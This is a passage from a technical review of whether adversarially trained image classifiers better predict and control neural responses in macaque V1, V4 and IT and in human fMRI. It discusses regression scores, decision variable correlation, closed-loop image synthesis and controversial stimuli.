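The index i labels the network's principal components. Wᵢ is the share of the neurons' response variance that lies along component i, and Eᵢ(p) measures how poorly the map predicts that variance after p images. Eᵢ(p) depends on the eigenspectrum, because a map needs fewer images to learn a high-variance component. A network therefore predicts neurons well if most of their variance lies along the network's high-variance components.

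The W values and the eigenspectrum can vary independently, so Canatar and colleagues calculated the V1 error for a hypothetical network with the eigenspectrum of a standard ResNet-50 and the W values of a robust one, and for the reverse combination. The robust network's W values gave a lower V1 error at both early and late stages. In the first half of the network, where the robust model had its advantage, swapping the eigenspectrum made almost no difference. Adversarial training thus seems to improve V1 prediction by changing what the network's main components represent rather than how quickly their variance falls off. The V1 recordings covered only 135 images of textures, so the result needs confirmation on a larger set.

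### Is the gain just a loss of fine detail?

Robust networks' components may represent coarser features. To test this, Kong and colleagues showed the networks 1,000 Gabor patches (patches of stripes with blurred edges) in ten orientations, ten stripe widths and ten positions of the stripes within the patch. For each unit in a network's best V1 layer, they found the stripe width that produced the strongest average response. They then compared the distribution of these preferred widths with the distribution De Valois and colleagues had measured in macaque V1.

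About three quarters of the macaque cells preferred between 1.4 and 5.6 stripes per degree of visual angle, and only about 4% preferred more than 8. In both standard and robust networks, many units preferred the finest stripes in the test, at 8.75 per degree. Kong and colleagues scored the match as

$$\text{score}=1-\max_i\,|F_{\text{model}}(i)-F_{\text{V1}}(i)|$$

where F(i) is the share of units or cells that prefer stripes no finer than those in bin i. Adversarial training raised the score from 0.763 to 0.817 for ResNet-50 and from 0.771 to 0.790 for ResNet-18. Across the 40 networks, this score correlated at 0.544 with robust accuracy and at 0.663 with V1 predictivity.

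Robust networks may therefore predict V1 better largely because they are less sensitive to fine detail. That would still be a similarity to V1, but a much more modest one than sharing the features people use to recognise objects. If this lower sensitivity is the whole explanation, a standard network trained on suitably blurred images should predict V1 just as well. The 40 networks did not include such a network.

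Some evidence suggests that adversarial training has effects beyond blurring. Kong and colleagues cite earlier work in which it made networks less sensitive to fine-grained noise but more sensitive to coarser noise, and blurring wouldn't obviously cause the second effect. They also point out that networks with a fixed first stage modelled on V1 resist small perturbations but do worse than adversarially trained networks against larger ones. Neither observation shows how much of the improvement in predicting V1 responses comes from anything besides coarser features.

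### Area V4

V4 neurons respond to more complex shapes and textures than V1 neurons, so a preference for coarse detail is less likely to explain a gain there. In *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, Ren and Bashivan (2024) used V4 recordings from three macaques shown two very different kinds of image. Each of the 640 natural-looking images showed a computer-rendered object on a random photographic background. The synthetic images contained abstract curves and textures that earlier experimenters had optimised with AlexNet, a standard network, to drive particular neurons strongly. Ren and Bashivan fitted their linear maps on natural-looking images only, then tested the maps on held-out natural-looking images and on the synthetic ones.

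All 38 networks did much worse on the synthetic images, where predictivity ranged from 0.35 to 0.61, than on the natural-looking ones, where it ranged from 0.68 to 0.84. Fitting the map for ResNet-50 on synthetic images instead improved its predictions of responses to those images, but it then barely worked on natural-looking ones. The fitted map evidently captured relationships that held only within one kind of image.

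Ren and Bashivan found that robust accuracy correlated significantly with how well networks predicted responses to the natural-looking images, mainly when they measured that accuracy under weak attacks. They found no significant correlation for the synthetic images. Yet most robust versions of ResNet-50 predicted responses to the synthetic images better than the standard version did, and the five networks that predicted those responses best had all gone through adversarial training.

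Ren and Bashivan also found that predictivity was highest at intermediate training budgets and lower at both ends, which may reconcile these results. If moderately robust networks do best and very robust ones do worse, the robust group can lead even though more robustness doesn't reliably mean a higher score. The five winners are also weaker evidence than five separate successes, because twelve of the 38 networks were robust versions of ResNet-50 that differed mainly in their training budget and so probably share many features.

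The improvement from adversarial training with a small budget of 0.25 was nearly uniform across neurons on natural-looking images, but on synthetic images it varied more and was particularly large for some neurons. Momentum Contrast, which trains a network without labels to recognise altered copies of the same image, also raised predictivity substantially on synthetic images.

Berrios and Deza (2022), in *Joint Rotational Invariance and Adversarial Training of a Dual-Stream Transformer*, tested adversarial training on a transformer, an architecture that lets every part of an image influence how the network processes every other part. Their best version, which combined adversarial training with training on rotated images, came second overall in the 2022 Brain-Score competition and had the highest V4 score of any model at the time. They also tested each method separately.

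| Training of the transformer | ImageNet accuracy | V1 | V2 | V4 | IT | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.05% | 0.473 | 0.274 | 0.478 | 0.484 | 0.500 |
| Rotated images | 79.22% | 0.458 | 0.288 | 0.495 | 0.503 | 0.547 |
| Adversarial | 64.60% | 0.497 | 0.343 | 0.508 | 0.519 | 0.441 |
| Both | 73.53% | 0.493 | 0.342 | 0.514 | 0.531 | 0.562 |

Adversarial training alone raised all four neural scores, even though ImageNet accuracy fell by more than 18 points. It also lowered the behavioural score, which measures how closely the network matches observers' choices. Training on rotated images, which doesn't involve worst-case perturbations, raised the V4 score by more than half as much. Each row describes a single network, and the winning network was also trained on some greyscale images, so small differences between rows may not mean much.

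Canatar and colleagues found no such benefit beyond V1. In V2, V4 and IT, a robust ResNet-50 predicted responses about as well as a standard one. Their robust model was trained with a maximum perturbation size of 3, twelve times the size Ren and Bashivan used to illustrate their V4 gains, which may be too large to show the benefit. Their recordings and images also differed from Ren and Bashivan's.

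Even so, the robust network's errors were concentrated in fewer components than the other network's. Suppose one network has four components that each contribute 0.1 to its error, while another has 100 that each contribute 0.004. Both total errors are 0.4, so the usual score would rate the networks as equal despite this difference.

### Comparing decisions in V4 and IT

Regression measures how well a network can predict all of a neuron's responses, including variation unrelated to recognising objects. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2026), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, focused on the part of the activity that distinguishes object categories. They used recordings from two macaques, with 100 V4 and IT neurons from each, made while the animals viewed 3,200 images of objects in eight categories, such as cars, planes and faces.

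An "observer" in their method can be either a monkey or a network. For networks, they used the activity of the layer just before the class scores. The procedure is as follows:

1. Choose two categories, such as cars and planes, and collect one observer's responses to the 400 images of each.
2. Reduce the responses to the same number of values per image for every observer. Qian and colleagues used 25 principal components. Without this step, a network with millions of units would have many almost equally good ways to separate the categories.
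3. Find the direction in this 25-dimensional space that best separates cars from planes.
4. Record how far along this direction each image falls. This number is the decision variable. An image near one end is an obvious plane, one near the other end is an obvious car, and one near the midpoint is ambiguous.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 for a second observer, and correlate the two observers' decision variables across the car images and, separately, across the plane images.
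6. Correct for noise, and average the results over all pairs of categories.

Step 5 treats the categories separately because any two observers that can tell cars from planes would otherwise show a high correlation. Within a category, the correlation is high only if the observers agree about which cars look most like cars and which look a bit like planes. Two observers can both be 95% accurate and still disagree completely about this.

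For the noise correction, Qian and colleagues split each observer's neurons or units into two halves and calculated decision variables from each half. If A₁ and A₂ are the results for one observer and B₁ and B₂ those for the other, the corrected correlation is

$$\rho=\frac{\big[r(A_1,B_1)\,r(A_1,B_2)\,r(A_2,B_1)\,r(A_2,B_2)\big]^{1/4}}{\big[r(A_1,A_2)\,r(B_1,B_2)\big]^{1/2}}$$

where r is the ordinary correlation. If the halves of each observer correlate at 0.8 with each other and at 0.4 with the other observer's halves, the corrected value is 0.5.

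| Observers | Average decision variable correlation |
|---|---|
| The two monkeys | 0.57 |
| 43 standard networks and the monkeys | 0.29 |
| 9 robust networks and the monkeys | 0.27 |
| Robust networks and each other | 0.69 |

The difference between 0.29 and 0.27 is small compared with the variation among networks, so it doesn't show that adversarial training made the match worse. But adversarial training did not narrow the large gap between networks and monkeys.

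The robust networks agreed with each other more than the monkeys agreed with each other, despite having different architectures. Adversarial training apparently pushes networks towards a common way of separating categories that differs from the monkeys', so agreement among robust networks is poor evidence that they agree with a brain. With model metamers, by contrast, the images that other networks recognised tended to be the ones that people recognised.

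Among the standard networks, higher ImageNet accuracy went with a lower correlation with the monkeys (r = −0.70). This fits Linsley and colleagues' finding that the most accurate networks have become worse at predicting IT. It also makes the result for robust networks more striking, because they usually have lower clean accuracy and so should have scored somewhat above average if accuracy were all that mattered.

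The comparison calls for caution because it rests on two monkeys that only looked at the images and never made a decision about them. The method infers what they would have decided if they had used the best linear readout of the recorded neurons. Qian and colleagues also note that the objects may matter less to monkeys than to people. They used only one late layer from each network and may have missed a better match in another layer, whereas Kong and colleagues and Ren and Bashivan searched for the best layer.

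### Why the measures give different verdicts

A network can do well on regression and badly on decision variable correlation. For example, IT might separate cars from planes mainly by how elongated they are, while a network relies mainly on wheels but has some units that respond to elongation. A linear map could then predict the neurons well by giving those units a large weight. But the network's best direction for separating the categories would still depend mostly on wheels, so its decision variables would correlate poorly with the monkeys'.

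The results also depend on which brain area is tested. The clearest gains from adversarial training are in V1, which Qian and colleagues did not test. A network could represent edges and stripes much as V1 does but combine them into categories differently from the brain.

The choice of measure does not explain all of the apparent disagreement. Canatar and colleagues used ordinary regression on recordings of responses to the same 3,200 images and also found little difference between standard and robust networks in V4 and IT. For these recordings, adversarial training brings no clear benefit on either measure.

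Even two measures of agreement on individual images can lead to different conclusions. Cohen's kappa measures how often two observers are right and wrong on the same images, beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance. Earlier researchers used it to show that networks agreed with each other much more than people agreed with each other, and that networks hardly agreed with people at all. Qian and colleagues applied kappa to the monkey recordings, using the same kind of fitted classifier for every observer. Standard networks averaged 0.23 with each other, close to the 0.22 between the monkeys, while networks and monkeys averaged 0.13.

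Qian and colleagues traced part of the difference to the accuracy gaps between networks and people in the earlier data, since kappa can't be high when one observer makes many more mistakes than the other. The earlier method had also converted the networks' 1,000 ImageNet classes into a few broad categories in a way that made the networks favour some answers. Shared biases of this kind raise kappa. When they simulated two observers who increasingly preferred the same answer, kappa changed substantially while the decision variable correlation stayed the same.

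The choice of benchmark also matters in larger comparisons. In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel examined 144 models and found that robustness correlated only weakly with a model's average similarity score but strongly with its scores on some individual benchmarks.

### Human brain scans

Functional MRI can measure responses throughout the human visual system. It tracks blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity, in small blocks of tissue called voxels. Each voxel contains many thousands of neurons, so functional MRI can't show whether a network matches individual neurons.

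Choksi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Effectively robust models better explain brain data on out of distribution stimuli*, compared 70 ImageNet-trained networks with fMRI responses. Their "effective robustness" is not robustness to adversarial perturbations. It measures how much better a network classifies unusual images than its ordinary accuracy would lead one to expect:

$$\text{effective robustness}=A_{\text{unusual}}-\beta(A_{\text{ordinary}})$$

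Here A is accuracy, and β is the trend that relates the two accuracies across many networks. If networks with 75% accuracy on ordinary photographs typically reach 40% on sketches, one that reaches 50% has an effective robustness of 10 points. A network with high effective robustness may still fail completely on the worst small perturbation an attacker can find.

In V1 and V2, networks with higher effective robustness to altered textures had representations more similar to the brain's, whether the people in the scanner had viewed natural or synthetic images. In V4 and IT, the relationship appeared only with synthetic images. Ren and Bashivan had found nearly the opposite for adversarial robustness in macaque V4, where the correlation appeared only with natural-looking images. The findings don't contradict each other, because they concern different kinds of robustness and measures of similarity,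 but neither supports a general claim that more robust networks are better models of the later visual areas.

Results for adversarially trained networks are also mixed in human fMRI. *Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose differences between predictive encoding models* reports that adversarial training made encoding models less sensitive to perturbations but less accurate at predicting responses. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes*, found that encoding models built on publicly available robust versions of ResNet-50 were about as accurate as those built on standard networks.

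### What a flexible linear map can hide

McNeal and Ratan Murty tested whether encoding models that predict equally well are really alike. They built encoding models from 14 standard networks and several robust ones, using brain scans of four people who each viewed the same 1,000 photographs. They focused on three regions that respond most strongly to faces, bodies and scenes, respectively. The encoding models were almost equally accurate.

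They then attacked the encoding models directly. An ordinary attack tries to change a network's label, but this one tries to change the predicted response r of a voxel:

$$s=\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}\,|r(x)-r(x+\delta)|$$

In a model built on a standard CLIP network, a barely visible change to a picture of a face pushed the predicted response of the brain's face region to the extreme end of its range. The same changes had little effect when shuffled among the pixels. Fitting a network to brain data therefore did not remove its vulnerability to adversarial perturbations. Models built on robust networks were far less sensitive to these perturbations.

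McNeal and Ratan Murty take this as evidence that robust networks are more brainlike, but they didn't measure how real brains respond to the altered images. Their argument depends on the plausible assumption that a change people can't see has little effect on these regions. They also come close to crediting robust networks for the property that researchers trained them to have.

Their comparison of standard models with each other doesn't have this problem. A perturbation that strongly changed one standard model's prediction usually had little effect on the others, and the models were most sensitive to nearly unrelated directions. Models that differ this much can't all match the brain's sensitivities. Ren and Bashivan found something similar on unaltered images, where models whose scores for a neuron differed by no more than 2% could make very different predictions about which images would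 excite it.

When many networks score nearly the same, a small lead is weak evidence about which one is closest to the brain. In their comparison using video, Höfling and colleagues found many distinct models whose scores were effectively equivalent, given the variation between people. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) tested whether more data would solve the problem, using human judgments instead of brain recordings. It fitted linear maps from 20 vision models to 4.5 million judgments about which of three objects was the odd one out. Each fitted model then generated simulated judgments, and the paper tested whether that model predicted them better than the other 19 did. Even with millions of simulated judgments, the model that generated them predicted them best less than 80% of the time. Guessing would identify the right model 5% of the time, so the scores are informative,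 but the best-scoring model is often the wrong one.

The usual test also measures only how well a network predicts neurons. A network with thousands of features can do this well even if most of those features have no counterpart in the brain. Muzellec and Kar (2025), in *Reverse Predictivity*, therefore used IT neurons to predict a network's units. The neurons predicted the units less well than the units predicted the neurons. This asymmetry did not appear when one monkey's neurons were used to predict another's, so it wasn't just a result of recording too few neurons. Adversarial robustness was one of several properties that affected how well the neurons could predict a network's units.

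Another approach is to restrict the map. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) proposes using only the kinds of map needed to convert one animal's responses into another's. If a network needs a more flexible map, it differs from the animals more than they differ from one another. The paper reports that such restricted maps can still predict responses well, so accurate prediction and identifying the right mechanism don't inherently conflict.

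Choosing different stimuli can also separate models that score alike. Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere (2025) studied hearing with sounds chosen to expose disagreements between networks, and found that robust networks predicted responses better across the entire human auditory cortex (*Universally Controversial Stimuli Reveal that Adversarial Robustness Improves DNN Prediction Accuracy*). Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied vision by altering images to push IT neurons in a chosen direction, and found that standard and robust networks with similar predictive scores could differ in how well they controlled the neurons (*Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*).

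## Experiments that use models to control neurons

Most tests of an encoding model use images that someone chose without consulting the model. In a control experiment, the experimenters use the model to make the images. They synthesise pictures that should make a particular neuron fire at a particular rate, then check whether it does. The pictures have to suit the neurons that the electrodes happen to reach, so the experiment runs as a closed loop, usually over two days:

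1. On the first day, show a monkey hundreds or thousands of photographs and record the response at each site. A site is one electrode channel, which often picks up several neighbouring neurons.
2. Overnight, fit a linear map from a network's features to each site's responses.
3. Follow the gradient of the fitted model to synthesise images that it predicts will raise or lower a site's firing by a chosen amount.
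4. On the second day, show these images to the same monkey and compare the recorded firing with the predictions.

### Why control is harder than prediction

For an image x, the encoding model predicts the response

$$\hat r(x)=w^{\top}\phi(x)+b$$

where φ(x) is the list of the network's features, w the fitted weights and b a constant. A predictivity score on photographs tests only the values of this function. Image synthesis follows its gradient,

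$$\nabla_x\hat r(x)=J_\phi(x)^{\top}w$$

where J records how quickly each feature changes with each pixel. The synthesised images therefore depend on how the network computes its features from pixels, as well as on which features go along with the neuron's firing.

Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, explain how a model can predict neural responses well but control them badly. Photographs vary a lot along some features and very little along others, especially those that reflect fine detail. Regression can get the weight of a low-variance feature badly wrong with almost no loss of predictive accuracy. But image synthesis changes features according to their weights, so a wrong weight makes it change the image in the wrong way.

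Suppose a neuron responds only to feature A, which has a standard deviation of 1 across photographs. The fitted model gives A the correct weight of 1, but it also gives a weight of 3 to an unrelated feature B, whose standard deviation is 0.01. On photographs, the model's predictions correlate with the neuron's responses at more than 0.999. But the quickest way to raise the prediction is to change B three times as much as A. Moving one unit in that direction raises the predicted response by 3.16 and the real response by only 0.32.

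According to the theory, the size of such errors depends on the number of photographs, the number of features and the noise in the neuron's responses. Recording time limits how many photographs can be shown, so two models with the same score may have quite different errors.

### Two networks with the same score

In *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared a standard ResNet-50 with a robust one. They recorded from two macaques' face patches, parts of IT that respond strongly to faces. They fitted both encoding models to responses to 800 photographs. At many sites, the two models predicted responses to other photographs almost equally well.

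Prince and colleagues made the test images with feature accentuation, a method related to feature visualization that starts from a photograph instead of noise. It changes this seed photograph along the model's gradient until the predicted response reaches a set level. The method uses no separate image generator, so whatever appears in the picture comes from the seed or the encoding model. They chose ten seeds and the five most reliable sites. For each site and model, they turned every seed into a series of 11 images whose predicted responses rose in regular steps from below the seed's response to above it, for a total of 110 images.

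The next day they showed the images to the monkey and correlated intended with recorded firing, averaging over the seeds.

| Average correlation over five sites (standard deviation) | Robust ResNet-50 | Standard ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| First monkey | 0.855 (0.055) | 0.470 (0.116) |
| Second monkey | 0.711 (0.123) | 0.308 (0.189) |

The standard network gave some control over the neurons, but much less than the robust network. In both animals, the gap between the networks was at least twice the spread among sites. Control was measured as a correlation, which can be high when firing rises in step with the model's prediction, even if the predicted firing rates are wrong.

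The robust network's changes strengthened coherent contours, such as the outline of a face, while the standard network's mostly altered textures such as hair and fur. This is the experimenters' own description, and they didn't have independent observers rate the images.

Prince and colleagues then synthesised images for which one model predicted strong firing and the other predicted suppression. Only the robust model's predictions correlated positively with the recordings. Wang (2025) reports in *Talk at VSS2025 Symposium Model-optimized stimuli* that firing rose for images that only the robust model favoured and fell for images that only the standard model favoured. Wang concludes that the models share the features that matter for predicting responses to photographs, and that the features unique to the standard model are more "spurious". Because the models made opposite predictions, they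 were unlikely to both succeed, so the result shows that the robust model is better without establishing how accurate it is.

The size of the image changes could explain part of the gap. The sweeps match the two models on predicted response, and a robust network usually needs a larger change to reach a given prediction. Its images may have changed the neurons' responses more simply because they differed more from the seeds. The standard model would still be wrong, since it predicted that its smaller changes would be enough, but its error would be mainly about how strongly neurons react to small changes and less about which features they prefer. However, when Gaziv and colleagues altered photographs for human observers, both kinds of network had the same limit on pixel changes, and the standard network's changes still had little effect.

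### More animals and more networks

Ten sites in two monkeys is a small sample, though each site served as its own control because it was tested with both models' images. A bigger limitation is that the experiment used only two networks. More sites or seeds would improve the estimate of the difference between them, but would still provide only one comparison between adversarial and standard training. Face patches are also specialised, and neurons tuned to the outline of a face might respond more strongly to images from any network that emphasises outlines.

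Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, describes a larger version of the experiment with five macaques and ten networks, including AlexNet, ResNets, vision transformers and adversarially trained versions. The recordings came from V3 (an area between V2 and V4), V4 and the front part of IT. The team again used ten seeds and 11 response levels, and picked the best-predicting layer of each network for each channel. Apart from AlexNet, most networks predicted responses to held-out photographs about equally well, but only the images from the adversarially trained ResNet and transformer consistently changed firing as intended. Correlations passed 0.8 for the best channels.

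The larger experiment makes it less likely that the first result was specific to ResNet-50 or face patches. Reznik and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper by the same group as showing stronger neural control with adversarially trained networks than with non-robust ones. The evidence still comes from one group and only a few robust networks.

The group's systematic evaluation, as Wang and colleagues summarise it, also helps explain why some models controlled neurons poorly. These models tended to change fine detail in the images, which had less effect on the neurons. Yet some of them could predict which images made with other models would work, so they must contain a good deal of correct information about the neurons, even though following their gradients doesn't lead to effective images.

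This fits the geometric account of adversarial training, in which a robust network responds less to changes that lead away from realistic images. The regression would then have fewer misleading directions to use. But it also suggests an easier remedy, which is to use synthesis methods that keep the images close to natural ones, as Wang and colleagues propose. If a standard network controlled neurons just as well under that restriction, the advantage of robust networks would come mostly from their usable gradients, not from better information about what neurons respond to.

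Whether that would make robust networks less brainlike depends on what a model of IT should reproduce. Prince and colleagues consider the gradient part of the test because it shows how the network computes a feature, not just whether the feature is present. Someone who only wants to know which information IT represents could reasonably disregard a bad gradient that a simple restriction can fix.

### Steering several sites at once

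Raising the firing of one neuron is easier if it doesn't matter what the others do. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, tried to shift a small IT population in a chosen direction while leaving the rest of its response to the photograph unchanged. If f(x) lists the responses of n sites and δ is the perturbation, the change in the population's response is

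$$\Delta=f(x+\delta)-f(x)$$

For a target direction û, a list of n numbers scaled to length 1, they split this change into an intended effect and a side effect:

$$\text{intended}=\Delta\cdot\hat u\qquad\qquad \text{side effect}=\frac{\|\Delta-(\Delta\cdot\hat u)\,\hat u\|_2}{\sqrt{n-1}}$$

The researchers measured the intended effect and the side effect in units of σ, the standard deviation of a site's responses across about 50 natural images, after adjusting for correlations between sites. A site's responses normally span about 4σ from lowest to highest. They searched for perturbations that maximised the predicted intended effect while keeping the predicted side effect below a limit set between 0.1σ and 0.5σ.

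The encoding model used a robust ResNet-50 trained against perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of up to 2. Gaziv and colleagues fitted it to responses to at least 10,000 photographs, more than ten times as many as Prince and colleagues used. They ran six experiments in three monkeys, usually with about ten sites.

In the simplest experiment, the researchers altered 50 photographs to try to raise firing at one of seven sites at a time. The average increases at three target sites were 5.4σ, 3.8σ and 3.5σ, and the other sites usually changed little. The first site averaged 514 spikes per second on the altered photographs, compared with a range of 54–294 on the originals. The second averaged 252, above its original range of 78–223. The third averaged 152, near the top of its original range of 27–164.

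Four further experiments used target directions that involved several sites. The intended effect was typically 2.7σ. For single images, it averaged 2.6 times the side effect across experiments. This ratio rose to 4.9 when Gaziv and colleagues averaged the responses over images before computing it, because the side effects pointed in different directions and partly cancelled. A brain area that combines signals from IT over a second or two might benefit from the same cancellation.

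These ratios make the control look more precise than it is because they divide the side effect by √(n − 1), a sensible way to compare populations of different sizes. For ten sites the divisor is 3, so an intended shift of 2.7σ with a ratio of 2.6 comes with a total unintended shift of about 3.1σ across the other nine dimensions, which is about as large as the intended shift. IT contains roughly 10 million neurons, and the experiments can't show what happened to those without an electrode nearby.

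In three of the four experiments, Gaziv and colleagues tested the eight directions that the model predicted would be easiest to achieve and the two it predicted would be hardest, out of 637 candidates. In the fourth, they sampled directions evenly from the whole pool. The average of 2.7σ is therefore probably higher than it would be for a typical direction.

The model ranked the directions broadly correctly but predicted larger effects than the neurons showed. Simulations run before the recordings predicted average effects of about 4σ to 10σ, depending on the direction. Gaziv and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the mismatch: individual monkeys differ in ways that one network can't capture, the network models the ventral stream incorrectly, or the mapping from the network to the recorded sites is inaccurate.

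They examined the last possibility by replacing the monkey with units from the network itself. In this simulation the network was a perfect model by construction, so only the map could be wrong. Even with as many mapping images as ImageNet contains, the ratio of intended effects to side effects was five times lower than predicted. Overprediction is therefore weak evidence that the network differs from IT, since a correct network would overpredict too. Synthesis also favors images for which the fitted model's predictions are too high, because it selects images by those predictions.

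The method also worked in conditions closer to ordinary viewing. Gaziv and colleagues photographed 12 scenes with a phone, cut each into eight crops and showed each crop for about 180 milliseconds, like a series of glances. They chose 11 target patterns of change across six dimensions of the population's activity, which spelled "MIT" when plotted together as a grid. The letters were recognisable in the recorded responses, and the effects were about as strong as in the standard laboratory setting (2.9σ versus 3.2σ).

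However, the animal experiments did not include a standard network, so they show that a robust network is good enough to steer small groups of IT sites, but not that robustness is necessary. The only comparisons were simulated. Seven Adobe Photoshop edits, such as ordinary image enhancements, had much weaker predicted effects, and a single fixed perturbation added to every photograph had a predicted average effect of about zero.

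### Attacking IT neurons directly

The experiments so far treat sensitivity to small changes as an opportunity for control. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, measured the sensitivity itself. Because they couldn't compute gradients through a brain, Guo and colleagues built a substitute for 21 IT sites in a monkey and improved it over six days:

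1. Start with a robust ResNet-50 and a random linear map to the 21 sites.
2. Use this model to find small perturbations that should change each site's firing as much as possible, in either direction.
3. Show the monkey the original and perturbed images in random order, and record the responses.
4. Retrain the whole model on these responses, and repeat with new photographs the next day.

The procedure is a kind of adversarial training that uses feedback from neurons. For perturbations of ℓ2 size 1, the measured effect on the neurons grew 2.7-fold between the second day and the sixth. Random noise and blending in part of another image had much less effect, which helps explain why earlier experiments hadn't revealed this sensitivity.

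To compare neurons with network units, Guo and colleagues divided the largest change in response by the typical variation across unaltered photographs:

$$\tilde s_i(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{\sigma_i}\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}|r_i(x)-r_i(x+\delta)|\Big]$$

Here r is the response of site or unit i, and σ is its standard deviation across photographs. The IT sites were about ten times less sensitive than units in the late layer of a standard ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than units in two robust networks trained at a budget of 3.

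The neurons may be more sensitive than Guo and colleagues estimated. The researchers used exact gradients to attack each network unit and took the best of 100 attacks, but they had only an imperfect model of the neurons to work with. They also chose a statistical estimate of the neurons' sensitivity that errs on the low side. A better attack could only raise that estimate, which would shrink the neurons' robustness advantage over the standard network and put them further behind the robust networks.

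On this measure, adversarial training brings units much closer to IT but slightly overshoots. Similar amounts of sensitivity don't show that neurons and units are sensitive to the same changes. The attacks are better evidence of that, because a perturbation designed by starting from a robust network did affect real neurons.

Guo and colleagues had also screened networks with different training budgets and layers by overall similarity to IT, prediction of IT responses, and how well perturbations made for a layer transferred to the neurons without a fitted map. All three measures favoured the same layer of a network trained at a budget of 2. The perturbation test separated the candidates most clearly, which supports the view that controlling neurons reveals differences between models that predicting responses can miss.

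Sites also lost their apparent preference for particular categories. Guo and colleagues took photographs from the category that each site responded to least and perturbed them to raise its firing. At one site that responded weakly to dogs, a perturbation of size 2.5 was enough to make dog photographs as effective as the site's preferred category. Across 17 sites, the average size needed was 4.0. At size 10, the perturbed images produced an average of 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for the preferred categories, yet they usually didn't look like members of those categories.

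Guo and colleagues point out that earlier experiments had already used standard networks and image generators to drive V4 and IT neurons strongly, but with effectively no limit on how much an image could change. The case for robust networks therefore depends on how well they can control neurons with small image changes and produce precise levels of firing.

### Sensitive neurons and stable perception

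Perturbations of size 1 measurably changed the firing of IT neurons, although a perturbation of this size is smaller than turning one pixel from black to white. Yet when Guo and colleagues asked 50 online participants whether two images shown in quick succession were identical, the participants detected these perturbations with 51% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The participants were right on 97.4% of trials with two obviously different images, so they were paying attention.

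Guo and colleagues offer two explanations. Human recognition may be less robust than it seems, or the brain may correct the errors of individual neurons by combining signals from many neurons, either within IT or at a later stage of processing.

The first has some support, since perturbations from robust networks can change people's category judgments. But Gaziv and colleagues found strong effects at a size of 30, whereas the neural attacks used sizes of 1 to 10. People's recognition appears to remain reliable at sizes that already change the responses of single neural sites a great deal.

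The second explanation could start with simple averaging rather than a special mechanism. If a later area averaged 1,000 neurons, pushing one of them by 3σ would move the average by only 0.003σ. An attacker could target the average instead, but we can infer little about how far a whole population can be pushed from how far one neuron can be. Robust networks likewise have units nearly as sensitive as IT sites, yet they keep their labels under many small perturbations.

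The 2025 population experiments suggest something similar. Gaziv and colleagues describe their perturbations as nearly imperceptible, even though the neural effects were large, and suggest that many different IT states may correspond to much the same percept. This remains a hypothesis because they judged visibility by eye and didn't measure what the monkeys or people perceived. Shifting more of the population at once, while testing what the animal reports, would show how much IT activity can change before the percept changes.

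### What IT sensitivity means for fMRI models

McNeal and Ratan Murty argue that robust networks are more brainlike models of human fMRI responses because small perturbations barely change their predictions. This assumes that changes people can't see hardly affect the brain, but such changes do alter the firing of IT neurons. A voxel pools many neurons, so its response may well be more stable than a single site's, but neither experiment measured this.

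The perturbations in the fMRI analysis had an ℓ2 size of 5, which pilot tests suggested people couldn't detect. Since IT sites respond to changes of that size, a perfectly stable model could be as wrong as a very fragile one. The right level of sensitivity for a voxel has to be measured, and could lie between those of the standard and robust networks.

For the 50 best-predicted voxels in a region, McNeal and Ratan Murty also found the set of image directions that most change each network's predicted responses. These sets overlapped more among robust networks than among standard ones, and only modestly between the two groups. As with the decision variables of Qian and colleagues, similarity among robust networks doesn't necessarily mean that they match a brain.

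Their most useful result for future control experiments came when they fixed the size of the predicted effect and let the perturbation grow as large as necessary. With robust networks, this produced recognisable changes. Raising the predicted response of the face region made images more face-like, and lowering it removed facial features. For the scene region, raising the prediction turned people into parts of the background, and lowering it blurred or erased parts of the scene. For the body region, the changes emphasised or removed body parts. With standard networks, including the most stable one, the images looked unchanged because a tiny perturbation was enough to reach the target.

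Perturbations from robust networks also changed the predictions of other models more reliably. This is partly because they were larger, but noise of the same size had less effect. All of these results come from encoding models, and McNeal and Ratan Murty present the altered images as untested predictions for later brain experiments. The predictions for the face images are fairly likely to hold, since researchers already know that the face region responds to faces. A more informative test would use images on which a standard and a robust model make opposite predictions, as Prince and colleagues did in monkeys.

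## Tests that expose disagreement between robust models and people

Researchers have also compared models' category judgments, using people's judgments as the standard. These comparisons provide the strongest behavioural evidence against the idea that robust models are generally humanlike.

### Images that two models label differently

Two classifiers that label nearly every test photograph correctly also agree on nearly every one, so ordinary tests can't show which is more humanlike. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, imagine a network that separates pets from wild animals by traces the camera leaves in the image. It could be very accurate without using any information about the animal, because owners photograph pets with phones and professionals photograph wild animals with better equipment.

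Their remedy is to synthesise images that two models confidently label differently, which they call controversial stimuli. Suppose model A should see a 7 and model B a 3. If p(y | x) is the probability a model gives to class y being present in image x, the search maximises

$$c(x)=\min\{\,p_A(7\mid x),\;1-p_A(3\mid x),\;p_B(3\mid x),\;1-p_B(7\mid x)\,\}$$

The score is high only if all four terms are high, so each model has to be confident that its own digit is present and the other digit is absent. The search starts from noise and follows the gradient of this score. A person can't agree with both models, so every clear answer is evidence against at least one of them. People label the images after they are generated, so researchers don't have to assume, as they do with ordinary adversarial examples, that the perturbation left the true label unchanged.

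Golan and colleagues compared nine classifiers of handwritten digits with the judgments of 30 participants, and seven CIFAR-10 classifiers with the judgments of 60. Participants rated how likely each image was to contain each of the ten categories, and a model's score was the correlation between its probabilities and those ratings.

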